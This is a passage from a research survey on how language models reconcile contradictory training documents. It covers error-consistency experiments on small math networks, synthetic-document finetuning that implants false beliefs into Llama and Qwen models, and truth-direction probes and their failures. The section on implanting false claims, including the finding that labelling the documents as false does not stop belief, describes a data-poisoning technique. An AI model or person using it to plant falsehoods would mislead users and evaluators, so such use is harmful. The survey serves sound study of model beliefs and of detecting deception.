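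### Reliability, consensus or genre

A model that gives more weight to a newspaper than to a novel might be tracking how often such texts are right, how well they agree with the rest of the corpus, or only what kind of text they are. These three properties are usually correlated, so most tests cannot show which one the model is tracking.

Li and colleagues kept the styles the same and changed only which style the other texts supported. The preference changed with the support, so genre alone does not explain the results. Genre seems to be a cue that a model has learned to associate with agreement.

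Reliability is much harder to separate from consensus, because a model can only learn that a source is reliable by comparing it with other documents. If most of those documents are wrong about a subject, an accurate source will look unreliable on it.

The two can still differ when a source agrees with other documents on most subjects but contradicts them on one. A model that tracked reliability might then accept the source's claim, as the Dawid–Skene method did when it chose the answer of two authors with better records over that of three others. The model would have to accept a claim that other documents reject because they confirm the source's other claims. Pythia did something close to this when the tags were 95% dependable, because it accepted the reliable source's definitions even when they did not fit the questions. But the source was wrong in exactly those cases, so accepting its definitions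 made Pythia's answers worse.

With more natural sources, models seem to favour the majority view. Schuster and colleagues found that repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse a model's preference for the more credible source. A model that tracks consensus would treat the repetition as further agreement.

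## What a model learns when the false documents agree with one another

When the false documents all follow one rule, the correct answer loses its advantage over scattered mistakes. Krestnikov trained networks on mathematics problems with both a correct and a wrong solution, and varied the kind of error to test which account a network then learns. Krestnikov has since withdrawn several claims from the first version of the paper.

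### Random errors and a single false rule

Each of the main corpora has 5,000 problems in multi-step arithmetic, factoring, solving equations and differentiation, all solved step by step. In the random version, a step goes wrong unpredictably, so that 6x + 15 − 4x might become 2x + 11 instead of 2x + 15. In the coherent version, every problem of a given type follows the same false rule, such as expanding a(b + c) as ab + c. The networks had 3.5 million to 86 million parameters, which started at random values, so the corpus was their only source of mathematics.

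Researchers usually test such a network by giving it pairs of solutions, one correct and one wrong, and counting how often it assigns the correct one a higher probability. When the errors were random, the largest networks did so on 87.4% of pairs, which looks like a strong preference for the truth.

However, a network can pass the test without any such preference, because the probability of a wrong solution is split among many errors. The problems in this test have 12 possible random errors on average. If a network gives the correct solution a probability of 50% and spreads the rest evenly over the errors, each error gets about 4%, so the correct solution is rated more likely in every comparison.

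Krestnikov therefore compares the correct solution with all the wrong solutions that the program generating the errors could have produced:

share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + P(wrong₁) + P(wrong₂) + …].

A frequency matcher scores exactly 50% on this measure, however many forms the error can take. The table compares the two measures. The last column covers only problems whose correct and false solutions have the same length.

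| Parameters | Random errors: pairs won by the correct solution | Random errors: share of the correct solution | One false rule: share of the correct solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 46.7% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 48.3% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 48.1% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 49.3% |

At 86 million parameters, the networks give the correct solution 59.0% of the probability, nine points above even. The usual test, on pairs, puts the same networks 37 points above even. So there is a preference for the correct solution over random errors, but it is about a quarter of the size the usual test suggests.

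Small networks give some probability even to wrong solutions they have never seen. With a similar corpus that contained no false solutions, the correct solution's share was 99.7% at 86 million parameters but only 64.1% at 3.5 million. The smaller networks' low shares therefore do not mean that they are biased toward errors, and they could even have a small bias toward the truth that the shares don't reveal.

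The 59.0% could also be slightly too high, because the measure leaves out any solution that the error program could not have produced. A network that gave 50% to the correct solution, 35% to the listed wrong ones and 15% to other strings would also score about 59%, without favouring the correct solution. Krestnikov acknowledges that the checks on error-free corpora do not rule out a bias in networks trained on contradictions. A second corpus, in which each problem usually had only one solution, gave almost the same figure at 86 million parameters (59.4%). The networks also favoured correct solutions when errors outnumbered them. With four random errors for each correct solution, the networks gave the correct one 36%, while a frequency matcher would give it 20%.

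When the false solutions all followed a single rule, the networks showed no preference for the correct solution at any size. They favored it slightly less than 50% of the time. Krestnikov attributes most of the shortfall to length, because the false solutions were about half a character shorter on average and shorter strings tend to be more probable. Among solutions of equal length, the share was close to 50%.

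When the false rule was more common than the correct one, the networks usually followed it. Krestnikov tested this on the smallest networks using pairs, which are a fair test here because one rule produces only one wrong solution. The networks chose the false solution in 72% of pairs when it made up 60% of the corpus, 85% when it made up 70%, and 90% when it made up 80%. A network that followed frequency perfectly would have chosen the more common rule every time, so these networks followed the majority imperfectly.

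When the 86-million-parameter networks wrote solutions to 500 new problems, they were right 52.8% of the time after training on random errors and 35.5% after training on the false rules. They always chose the most probable next character, so the split among the wrong answers could explain this difference too.

Krestnikov tried something similar on 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs, replacing names consistently so that France always became Japan and Paris always became Tokyo. After training on equal amounts of true and altered text, the networks preferred the true version of a new paragraph in only 46% to 49% of pairs. Replacing names at random gave no usable result because there were too many possible wrong versions to add up.

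### The failed tests of compression

The first version of the paper argued that networks prefer correct solutions because the correct rule is easier to compress. Its main evidence came from corpora with several false rules for each type of problem, where each wrong solution followed one of these rules at random. The networks preferred the correct solution in 47% of pairs when there was one false rule and in 79% when there were two. With two false rules, a description of the corpus needs extra bits to record which one each problem follows, so the increase seemed to show that the networks were avoiding the longer description.

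But the correct solution's share of the probability was 47.9% with one false rule and 47.8% with two. The second rule had only split the probability of the wrong solutions between two forms, which made each of them easier to beat. Krestnikov now uses the experiment to show how misleading the test on pairs can be.

Another experiment, the ladder, lengthened a single false rule. The rule added a constant to the product of two numbers, taking the constant from a table with 1, 4, 16 or 64 entries. If networks favour the shorter account, the correct solution should gain as the table grows. At 86 million parameters, its share rose from 55.6% to 71.8% when measured against only the wrong solution in the corpus, but was 55.6%, 51.9%, 52.6% and 51.3% for the four table sizes when measured against every wrong solution the table allowed. The apparent rise occurs because a network that has not learned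 the table spreads its probability over the entries.

Krestnikov has therefore withdrawn the claim that the preference for the truth grows with the length of the false rule. Krestnikov also no longer claims that the preference for correct solutions over random errors appears at every size, or that coherent errors score below chance, which was an effect of the shorter solutions. Compression remains a possible explanation for the difference between random and coherent errors, but neither experiment supports it.

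The first rung of the ladder is an exception to the main finding. Its table has one entry, so the rule adds the same constant every time. Although this is a single coherent falsehood, the correct solution's share was 55.6% at 86 million parameters and 62.6% at 3.5 million. Krestnikov has no measured explanation, but notes that the rule changes only the first multiplication and leaves the rest of the solution correct. If later steps also contain multiplications, correct multiplications would outnumber false ones in the corpus, which might be enough to make the model favour the correct solution.

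### Errors that a network can learn to predict

The share of the correct solution did change when the errors became predictable. In these experiments, Krestnikov tested larger networks, with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, on new problems. In one corpus, each error was drawn at random from a set of about 17. In another, the last digit of a number in the problem determined the error, so a network could learn to predict it.

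At 474 million parameters, the correct solution's share was 54.9% with random errors and 43.4% with predictable errors. The shares were similar at 3.08 billion parameters, at 56.6% and 43.7%. With a single false rule, the share stayed within a point of an even 50% at each of these sizes.

Although the share was below 50%, the correct solution was still almost twice as probable as the predictable error at 474 million parameters. Together, the averages imply that about 43% of the probability was on the correct solution, a little under a quarter on the predictable error, and roughly a third on the other wrong solutions. A network that had fully learned the pattern would have split the probability equally between the correct solution and the predictable error. The networks may therefore have moved towards the false pattern, or they may only have become less confident in the correct solution.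 Krestnikov cannot tell which happened, because the saved results contain only ratios of probabilities.

A predictable error also takes fewer bits to store than a random one, so the result fits the compression explanation. But it would also fit any other explanation in which predictability matters.

This is one author's work on small networks, and almost all of it concerns formal mathematics. The billion-parameter networks had two runs per condition and trained on the equivalent of less than half their corpus. In a 413-million-parameter network with the older GPT-2 design, the preference for correct solutions over random errors nearly disappeared (51.2%), so that preference may depend on the architecture. The result for coherent rules is better supported, because it held at every size and on every corpus, apart from the first rung of the ladder, and frequency matching predicts it.

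### Training a knowledgeable model on a consistent falsehood

Krestnikov's networks had no earlier knowledge for a false rule to contradict. But Llama 3.3 70B had learned what temperature people bake cakes at before Slocum and colleagues trained it on the false documents about baking. They did the same with 23 other false claims, one at a time.

For each claim, the researchers started with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the claim is true, including background and consequences. An AI model then turned this description into news articles, academic papers, textbook passages and other documents. The researchers mixed in an equal number of ordinary web pages, because a model trained without them tended to bring up the false claim in unrelated conversations.

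A model might learn to repeat such a claim without otherwise relying on it. Slocum and colleagues tested whether the model used the claim in tasks that depended on it indirectly. For the claim that bakers use 450°F, they asked the model to write code for a smart oven, give safety rules for commercial bakeries, and estimate what a bakery spends on maintaining its equipment. They also challenged the claim directly by telling the model that it had just learned something false and should reason from first principles, asking it to find the errors in a passage that contained the claim, and having a second AI model argue against the claim for four turns.

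The model trained on the false documents used most of their claims in the indirect tasks and kept most of them when challenged. In the debates, it often tried to persuade its opponent by citing details from the documents. A model that had only read a claim in its instructions also used it in related tasks but often gave it up under pressure, so the effect of training was more durable than that of an instruction.

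Slocum and colleagues trained the reasoning model Qwen3-32B on six false claims, then told it to look for contradictions and had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens before answering. Longer reasoning had almost no effect on its belief in the claims, and in at most 10% of cases the model switched between accepting and rejecting a claim as it reasoned.

Labelling the documents as false had surprisingly little effect. The researchers put a notice at the top of every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make a model believe something false. When asked, the model could easily identify such documents as untrustworthy. Yet after training on them, it believed all but the most implausible claims as strongly as it did when the documents had no notice. It stopped believing the claims altogether only when the researchers trained it on conversations with an instruction to pretend that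 the claim was true. A model can therefore learn to produce a false account without believing it, but a warning in the documents is not enough to teach it to do so.

Two 2026 studies support the finding in other models. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained 25 copies of Qwen3-8B on 10,000 documents each, with a different false claim for each copy. They then counted how often terms like "false" and "wrong" appeared in the models' activations, using the Jacobian lens, which translates activations into words. These terms came up often when the original model processed a false claim. In a copy trained on that claim, they rarely came up for it, but they still came up for false claims the copy had not trained on. The copy could still recognise falsehoods in general, although the training had damaged its ability to tell real people and places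 from invented ones.

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues took 12 recent events whose true outcome Qwen3.6-27B had already learned, and trained it on questions and answers that gave a false outcome. In one version, the answers only asserted the false outcome. In the other, they also described what had followed from it, which made a coherent story. After training on the bare assertions, the model answered with the false outcome, but a probe often still rated the true one as more true. After training on the story, the probe rated the false outcome as more true for most of the events.

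### The falsehoods that did not take

Slocum and colleagues sorted their claims by how plausible they would seem to the model.

| Kind of false claim | Example | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data end | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Believed, but often plausible to the model beforehand |
| Event before the training data end | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Believed, and mostly kept under challenge |
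| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Believed, and mostly kept under challenge |
| Egregious error | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance | Used in some answers, often rejected under challenge |

The egregious claims left the model inconsistent. After training on the false law of gravity, it used the law to solve physics problems, but correctly identified it as false when asked to criticise a passage that stated it. The model had not reconciled the two accounts, and which one it used depended on the question. We would expect this if learning to predict contradictory documents preserves their contradictions.

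Across the 24 claims, the model's probability of giving the false answer before training accounted for about 60% of the variation in success on most tests. More documents and more varied ones could partly overcome a low starting probability. The model usually adopted plausible claims after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, while its belief in egregious claims kept rising beyond that. For the same amount of training, using 2,000 different documents instead of 40,000 reduced belief in one egregious claim from 80% to 50%.

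For six of the claims, Slocum and colleagues found that belief stayed level or rose with model size, from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. But Sutradhar and Roger, who also found most egregious claims hard to implant, suggest that more capable models may resist more because their existing beliefs are stronger. Neither study tested models close to today's frontier. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that researchers cannot assume this kind of training has worked, and have to check for the new belief as they would for any other.

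### Whether ties to other knowledge favour the truth

A false rule for expanding brackets contradicts very little else in Krestnikov's corpora. Facts about the world depend on one another much more, so a false claim about gravity conflicts with what a model has learned about planets, tides and satellites. The truth might therefore have an advantage in a large model that it lacked in the small networks.

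For an ideal reasoner, this advantage could be large. Suppose nine documents out of ten give the wrong year for a battle, so the odds are nine to one against the correct year. Suppose the reasoner is also sure of three separate facts, such as the date of a commander's death, each of which is three times as likely under the correct year as under the false one. Together, these facts multiply the odds in favour of the correct year by 27, to three to one. To keep the false year more likely, the false documents would have to change the linked facts too, and then the facts linked to those.

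This argument requires the model to connect the facts, and models often don't. Llama 2, for example, failed to name a mother's child. The model that used the false law of gravity in calculations still had enough knowledge to reject it, but applied that knowledge only when the question called for criticism.

The connections can also spread a falsehood. After the model was trained on the false law of gravity, its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars changed to fit the law. Slocum and colleagues found that using more varied documents had little effect on answers to direct questions about a claim but greatly increased the claim's influence on answers about related subjects. Their documents also explained away some of the conflicts. For example, a reader may wonder why the year is still the same length if gravity follows a different law, and the description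 of the false world can supply a reason.

The failure of the egregious claims is the best evidence that connections protect the truth, but how often the truth appears in documents might alone explain it. The correct law of gravity, for example, has many connections and also appears in a great many documents. The four kinds of claim differ in both respects, so these experiments cannot separate the two explanations.

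Krestnikov came closer to separating them in an experiment on small networks that made problems with a coherent error depend on checks from other areas of mathematics. The correct solution then won 70.9% of pairs at 3.5 million parameters, up from 47.2%, and 60.5% at 86 million, up from 51.4%. In another experiment, making correct problems from other areas a quarter of the corpus raised the correct solution's success on differentiation from 35% to 56% of pairs, although the gain shrank when they made up half. Both results fit the argument from connections, but they are suggestive at most because Krestnikov measured them only on pairs, the test that proved misleading elsewhere.

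Conditions in the experiments on large models also favoured the falsehood. The false documents came last and in large numbers, with no matching set defending the truth. In an ordinary corpus the two sides would appear together, and a false claim with far fewer documents than the true one would probably do worse. But a widely believed falsehood has usually lasted among readers who know the obvious facts, so it is more likely to resemble the claim about Roman concrete, which conflicts with little that most people write about, than the false law of gravity.

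## Whether directions in a model's activations mark truth or another consistent feature

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues trained a model to give false answers and used a probe to find out which outcome it still represented as true. If probes reliably detect what a model represents as true, and not some other consistent feature, they could also show whether a model has resolved the contradictions in its training documents, even if its outputs still imitate both sides.

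A network's activations at a given word are a list of several thousand numbers, which we can treat as a point in a space with one dimension per number. A truth direction is a direction in this space along which true and false statements separate. Such a direction might encode truth, but it might instead encode whether a statement matches most documents, the current speaker's beliefs, or the text the model predicts will come next. These features usually coincide. For example, "Paris is in France" is true, it matches most documents and most speakers' beliefs, and "France" is a likely word after "Paris is in". Telling the features apart requires statements on which they differ.

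### Contrast-consistent search

Researchers usually train a truth probe on statements that people have labelled true or false. But people cannot provide labels for questions they cannot answer, and the labels will contain any misconception people share. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search, which needs no labels. It relies on a simple kind of coherence, that "yes" and "no" cannot both be the right answer to a question.

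The method starts by building contrast pairs. Each pair is the same question followed once by "Yes" and once by "No", so exactly one version is true, as in "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The model reads both versions, and the researchers record its activations at the end of each.

The two texts differ most obviously in their last word, so the next step, normalization, tries to remove that word's effect. The researchers subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text's activation, and do the same for the "No" texts, so that both groups average zero.

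A probe now converts each normalized activation φ into a probability that the text is true:

p = σ(θ·φ + b).

Here θ is the direction that the probe reads, b is a constant, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If p⁺ is the probability for the "Yes" text and p⁻ the probability for the "No" text, training looks for the θ and b that minimise the average of

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

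The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe that always answers 0.5 meets this condition, but its second term is 0.25 per question. Always answering 0 makes the second term zero but the first term 1.

Suppose the probe gives p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.1 for the question about cats. The first term is (0.9 − 0.9)² = 0 and the second is 0.1² = 0.01. If we swap the two probabilities, the first term is (0.1 − 0.1)² = 0 and the second is still 0.01. The loss is the same, although the probe now assigns a probability of only 0.1 to cats being mammals.

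A probe that reverses every answer therefore does equally well. The method can sort texts into two groups, but its loss does not indicate which group is true. We saw the same problem with the five authors and seven claims, where reversing every verdict and every reliability fitted the table just as well. In their tests, Burns and colleagues scored the method using whichever labelling was more accurate. They suggest that statements joined by "and" could, in principle, identify the true group without labels.

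In the original experiments, across five language models and ten sets of questions, contrast-consistent search was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, corrected for any tendency to favour one answer, and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. When the prompt began with wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while contrast-consistent search stayed above 80%. Correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the model, so the drop may have come more from the unusual prompt than from the false answers. That makes the result weaker evidence that the method can find correct answers in a model's activations when the model's own answers are wrong.

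### Other features with a perfect score

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that many features besides truth minimise this loss. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it contains an even number of letters, a probe can give p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 when the question has the property, and the reverse when it does not. The two probabilities then always add up to one and the smaller is always zero, so the loss is zero, its lowest possible value.

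Their second theorem is that any probe can be changed to match any list of answers without changing its loss, provided the loss is corrected to treat high and low probabilities alike. Wherever the probe disagrees with the list, we replace both of its probabilities with one minus their value, so that 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.1 and 0.9. We can therefore reverse the answers to individual questions as well as to all of them at once.

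These theorems show only that such probes exist. A linear probe can only detect properties that the model represents along some direction, and a model probably has no direction for whether a text has an even number of letters. If it has directions for several properties, training the probe is likely to first find one that the model represents strongly. That property could be truth, but the loss gives no reason to expect it.

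Farquhar and colleagues had Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, read film reviews followed by the label "positive" or "negative". With ordinary prompts, contrast-consistent search and two other unsupervised methods classified the reviews well. The researchers then randomly added "Banana" to the end of half the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, which is chance. Many of the probes had instead learned to tell "Banana" from "Shed", some with 100% accuracy.

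In a more realistic version, the prompt introduced Alice, an expert whom everyone agrees with, and gave her a randomly chosen opinion of the review. The probes predicted Alice's opinion regardless of what the review said. With a model trained to follow instructions, the effect was as clear only when Alice repeated her opinion emphatically.

In another experiment, the prompt did not state Alice's opinion. The task was to choose a text's topic, and the worked examples in the prompt showed Alice answering correctly except when the topic was a company, because she dislikes capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the contrast-consistent probes gave the wrong answer that Alice would have given. These probes differed from the others only in the random values their training started from. The two other methods mostly stayed accurate.

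The last of these experiments added no artificial feature to the data. On TruthfulQA, accuracy improved when the prompt included an instruction to interpret questions literally and avoid common myths. A method that detected the model's knowledge should not depend on such an instruction, and there is no principled way to choose the right prompt.

The experiments with Alice do not prove that the probes detect a character's beliefs. As Farquhar and colleagues point out, a probe could predict her stated opinion by checking whether the word "positive" or "negative" in it matches the label at the end. Probes trained with labels did well in all of these experiments, so the activations still contained the right answers, but another feature was easier to find without labels.

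### How much the contrast pairs contribute

The consistency loss may contribute little to the method's accuracy. Burns and colleagues also tried a simpler method, which takes the difference between the two activations in each pair and finds the direction in which these differences vary most. It doesn't use consistency at all, yet it was right 70.1% of the time, compared with 71.2% for the full method. Farquhar and colleagues credit Scott Emmons with pointing this out, and they found that the two methods agree more often than their accuracy alone would explain.

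This makes sense if the result comes mostly from the contrast pairs themselves. The texts in a pair are identical except for the last word. Once normalization removes the effect of that word, the main remaining difference is often that one text is true and the other false.

The inserted word "Banana" doesn't cancel out, even though it appears in both texts of a pair. *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) explains that a model may represent combinations of features, so the effect of the label can depend on the inserted word. Suppose that, along some direction, the "positive" and "negative" texts differ by 3 when the prompt contains "Banana" and by 1 when it contains "Shed". Normalization subtracts the average difference, which is 2. This leaves +1 for every "Banana" pair and −1 for every "Shed" pair, so a probe can separate the two words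 perfectly.

Their remedy, cluster normalization, first averages the two activations in each pair and groups pairs with similar averages. It then normalizes each group separately. In the example, this subtracts 3 from the "Banana" pairs and 1 from the "Shed" pairs, and no difference remains. The information about truth survives because each average combines one true text and one false one, so the grouping cannot depend on which is which. With Mistral-7B and randomly chosen words, cluster normalization raised the accuracy of contrast-consistent search from 53% to 77% and the simpler method's accuracy from 51% to 81%. A probe trained with labels reached 94%.

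Laurito and colleagues also tried to repeat the experiment about companies on three other models, but ordinary contrast-consistent search stayed accurate on them, so the original result may be specific to Chinchilla.

They acknowledge that cluster normalization cannot separate a model's own knowledge from knowledge it simulates. Suppose a model has a direction for what members of some movement believe. In every contrast pair, exactly one text agrees with the movement, just as exactly one is true. The averaging therefore removes neither this direction nor the one for truth, and both satisfy the consistency loss equally well. Farquhar and colleagues expect language models to have many such directions, because knowing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps predict what they write.

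### Directions found with labelled statements

When a probe is trained with labels, the labels identify which side is true, but the probe may still learn some other property that coincides with truth in its training statements. Researchers check for this by testing the probe on statements of a different kind.

For *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Marks and Tegmark wrote simple statements about where cities are, what Spanish words mean and which of two numbers is larger, along with negated or opposite versions. Their simplest probe uses the direction from the average activation of the false statements to that of the true ones. Probes trained only on number comparisons were more than 95% accurate on the statements about Spanish words in the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2.

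Similar wording does not explain how well these probes transfer. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trained a classifier on the statements about cities and their negations, using only their words as input. This classifier scored 50% on negated statements about Spanish words, while Marks and Tegmark's probes scored 96% and 99%.

Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the model uses the direction. They prompted it to label a statement about a Spanish word as true or false, and added the truth direction to its activations while it processed a false statement. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model labelled the false statement true as confidently as it does a true one. With the direction learned from statements about cities and their negations, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 0.85. Subtracting the direction while it processed true statements scored 0.97. A direction found by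 logistic regression, the usual way to train a linear classifier, scored only 0.33 and 0.52, although it classified these statements about as accurately. A probe can therefore classify statements accurately without finding the direction that most affects the model's output.

Negation had defeated earlier probes. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain this with two directions. They approximate the activation for a statement as

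a = μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P.

Here μ is the average activation for the topic, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction t_G always points from false to true, while t_P points from true to false when the statement is negated.

In affirmative statements, the general truth direction t_G and the polarity-sensitive direction t_P always appear together as t_G + t_P, so a probe trained only on these statements learns the sum. A true negated statement contains t_G − t_P instead. If t_G and t_P are equally strong and at right angles, the sum and the difference are also at right angles, and the probe cannot tell true negated statements from false ones. If t_P is stronger, the probe labels true negated statements false and false ones true. Training on both affirmative and negated statements makes it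 possible to isolate t_G.

A classifier built on t_G in Llama 3 8B was 94% accurate on topics it had not trained on, compared with 85% for contrast-consistent search. It was also 94% accurate at distinguishing lies from honest replies in role-played scenes, such as one where an estate agent hides termites from a buyer. The same two directions appeared in the base model, so assistant training is not needed to produce them. Ravfogel and colleagues showed in small networks that learning to predict text can be enough to produce such directions if true statements tend to appear together.

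### How far the directions carry over

Later studies mostly report AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. A value of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the probe scores every false statement above every true one.

Whether a probe works on negated statements depends on the model. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes did better than chance on none of the topics with Llama 2 7B, four with Llama 3.1 8B, five with Llama 3.1 70B and all six with the assistant version of that model. Doing better than chance is a low standard, but the trend suggests that more capable models represent truth more consistently.

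The direction a probe finds also depends on the layer, or stage of processing, at which researchers read the activations. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) found that in the early layers of Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on statements about cities scored almost 0 on their negations, but by the middle layers it worked well. The direction that reverses under negation dominates early on and then fades, so the pair of directions that Bürger and colleagues found seems to belong to one stage of the model's processing.

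Poulis and colleagues then tested harder statements. Some of these stated exactly how many of five listed cities are in a given country. A probe trained on them had an AUROC of 0.82, but one trained on lists of two cities scored only 0.57 on the longer lists. Probes trained on arithmetic expressions with two operations scored below 0.65 on expressions with three. The probes worked best when the model could recall the answer. This matters for reconciled judgements because a model that combines conflicting documents has to work out something it may never have read.

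Unusual wording also weakens the separation between true and false statements. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025), Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues added typos to statements, negated them, changed their word order or translated them. Probes on Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.96 or higher on simple facts in their original wording, and the scores fell as the text became less like the model's training data. Because the researchers trained new probes on the altered statements, the drop shows that the activations themselves separated true from false less clearly, not just that old probes failed to transfer. This happened even on questions that the model answered correctly. Bürger and colleagues' probes had lost only a few percentage points on German translations. Those translations were checked by hand, whereas Haller and colleagues relied on machine translation, which may explain some of the difference.

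Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, compared five kinds of truth in Llama 3.3 70B: definitions, facts about the world, logic, facts within fiction and ethics. A probe trained on any one of these worked well on the others. But these probes scored only about 0.55 at detecting when the model had changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed to be an expert. A probe trained on all the data together worked on all of it, so a probe's failure to transfer does not prove that the model lacks a shared direction.

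But the model may not rely on that shared direction. When Ying and colleagues shifted the activations along it, the model's preference for correct answers weakened slightly, while shifting them along directions specific to one kind of truth strengthened that preference. Marks and Tegmark had found strong effects from their directions, but tested them on a narrow range of simple facts.

Further training does not necessarily destroy a truth direction. *Social Priors* (2026) fitted Bürger and colleagues' direction to Qwen3-32B and applied it, unchanged, to 15 versions of the model with different further training. Its AUROC on ordinary facts was between 0.94 and 1.00, but with the threshold set so that 1% of false statements passed as true, typically only half of the true ones did.

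### Truth and what the model expects to read

Negated statements separate truth from probability particularly well. After "The city of Paris is not in", Llama 2 70B gives "France" a higher probability than any other country, even though it makes the sentence false. Across the negated statements about Spanish words, the correlation between a statement's truth and the probability the model gave it was −0.89.

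Marks and Tegmark trained a separate probe on text that was neither true nor false, in which the last word was either the most likely one or the hundredth most likely. This probe did worse than chance on datasets where true statements tended to be less probable than false ones. The truth probes did well on these statements, so they must detect something other than how probable the text is.

Truth and likelihood are not completely separate, though. Adding the direction for likely text to false statements still scored 0.70 on the scale from 0 to 1 in the 13-billion-parameter model, and Marks and Tegmark could not explain why.

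### Truth and what the speaker believes

A model playing Charles Darwin will say that light travels through the luminiferous aether, which physicists of Darwin's time believed in. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B to play 15 historical characters. They used truth probes to score false claims that each character would have believed, on a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. After training, the model played the characters convincingly, but the scores of these claims rose by only 0.05. So the probes mostly tracked what the model had learned about the world rather than what the character was saying.

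More intensive character training raised the scores by 0.12. The largest change, 0.28, was on claims such as denials of historical atrocities, after training that made a model broadly misaligned. A probe may therefore work well when a model plays a role, but less well when training has changed its character more deeply.

A conversation can have a much greater effect. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) told Google's Gemma 3 27B that it was "opposite day" and gave it a few examples of reversed answers. The direction that had separated correct answers from incorrect ones now ranked them in reverse order. The researchers then fitted a new direction that worked both with and without this instruction.

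Even the new direction reversed on some questions during longer conversations. In one, the assistant gradually came to claim that it was conscious, and in another it described the spiritual power of chakras. The reversals affected answers about these subjects, while answers about basic science stayed roughly where they were. Replaying a conversation that another model had written had the same effect, but a science fiction story clearly presented as a story had a much smaller effect. When two characters argued about whether they were conscious, the scores swung back and forth.

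These results are consistent with a direction that tracks the current speaker's views on the subject of the conversation and the model's general knowledge on everything else. Sturgeon and colleagues found little change even on subjects their characters had views about, but they tested single statements rather than long conversations. Ying and colleagues also found that probes trained on ordinary facts could barely distinguish true statements from false ones when a prompt asked the model to pretend to be dishonest, which suggests that the speaker matters.

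### Truth and what most documents say

Marks and Tegmark chose simple, uncontroversial statements so that the model would probably have learned which were true. They acknowledge that their experiments therefore cannot distinguish truth from common belief. Most of the later tests have the same limitation because they reuse these statements or similar ones.

Truth probes have tended to match the training documents when researchers made those documents contradict the truth. After Slocum and colleagues trained a model on thousands of documents that supported a false claim, their probes rated the claim as true, strongly in multiple-choice questions and more moderately in conversations. This doesn't mean that the probes malfunctioned, because a probe can only detect what the model has learned, and the documents had changed that.

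In experiments by Ying and colleagues on models with ordinary training, probes trained on facts about the real world also classified the statement that Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor as true. Frodo never existed, but documents about him agree on what he did. A direction that marks agreement with the relevant documents would explain this result, but so would one that marks truth within the world the sentence describes.

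The historical claims are harder to interpret. After the character training, false claims that the characters would have believed scored 0.43, compared with 0.86 for true claims that people of their time also accepted. Training had raised the score of the false claims by only 0.05, so they must have started at about 0.38, well above the average false statement. Old documents that support these claims may have influenced the score, or the model may have been less certain about them than about obvious falsehoods.

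A decisive test would use claims that most of the training documents get wrong, but that a careful reader could correct from the remaining evidence. If the truth direction marked the corrected claims as true, that would be good evidence that the model had reconciled its documents and not just learned which claim was most common. TruthfulQA comes close, because its questions concern popular misconceptions. But many documents debunk those misconceptions, and Farquhar and colleagues' results depended on whether the prompt warned against myths.

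Even a direction that matched the correction would not by itself show that the model treats the correction as true. Joshi and colleagues trained arithmetic networks that kept both sets of answers, so a probe trained on the false answers also worked. To show that a model treats one set as true, researchers would have to find that it relies on that set when nothing in the text indicates who is speaking.

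## Whether training for internal coherence makes a model's judgements more accurate

Researchers can also make a model reconcile its judgements and check whether it becomes more accurate. They have a base model judge many claims, then search for the set of judgements that fits together best and train the model on that set. This is a form of unsupervised elicitation, which means getting a model's own judgements without giving it correct labels. The main example is Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which Wen, Ankner and colleagues introduced in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025).

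### How the method chooses its labels

ICM starts with a list of claims, such as proposed solutions to mathematics problems, and labels each one "True" or "False". Its score for a complete set of labels, D, has two parts.

The first part, mutual predictability, measures how well the model can guess each label from all the others. The program puts the other claims and their labels in a prompt, adds the remaining claim, and records the probability that the model gives to that claim's label. It does this for every claim and adds up the logarithms:

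P(D) = Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled claims),

where xᵢ is a claim and yᵢ is its label. A high total means that the labels follow some pattern that the model recognises.

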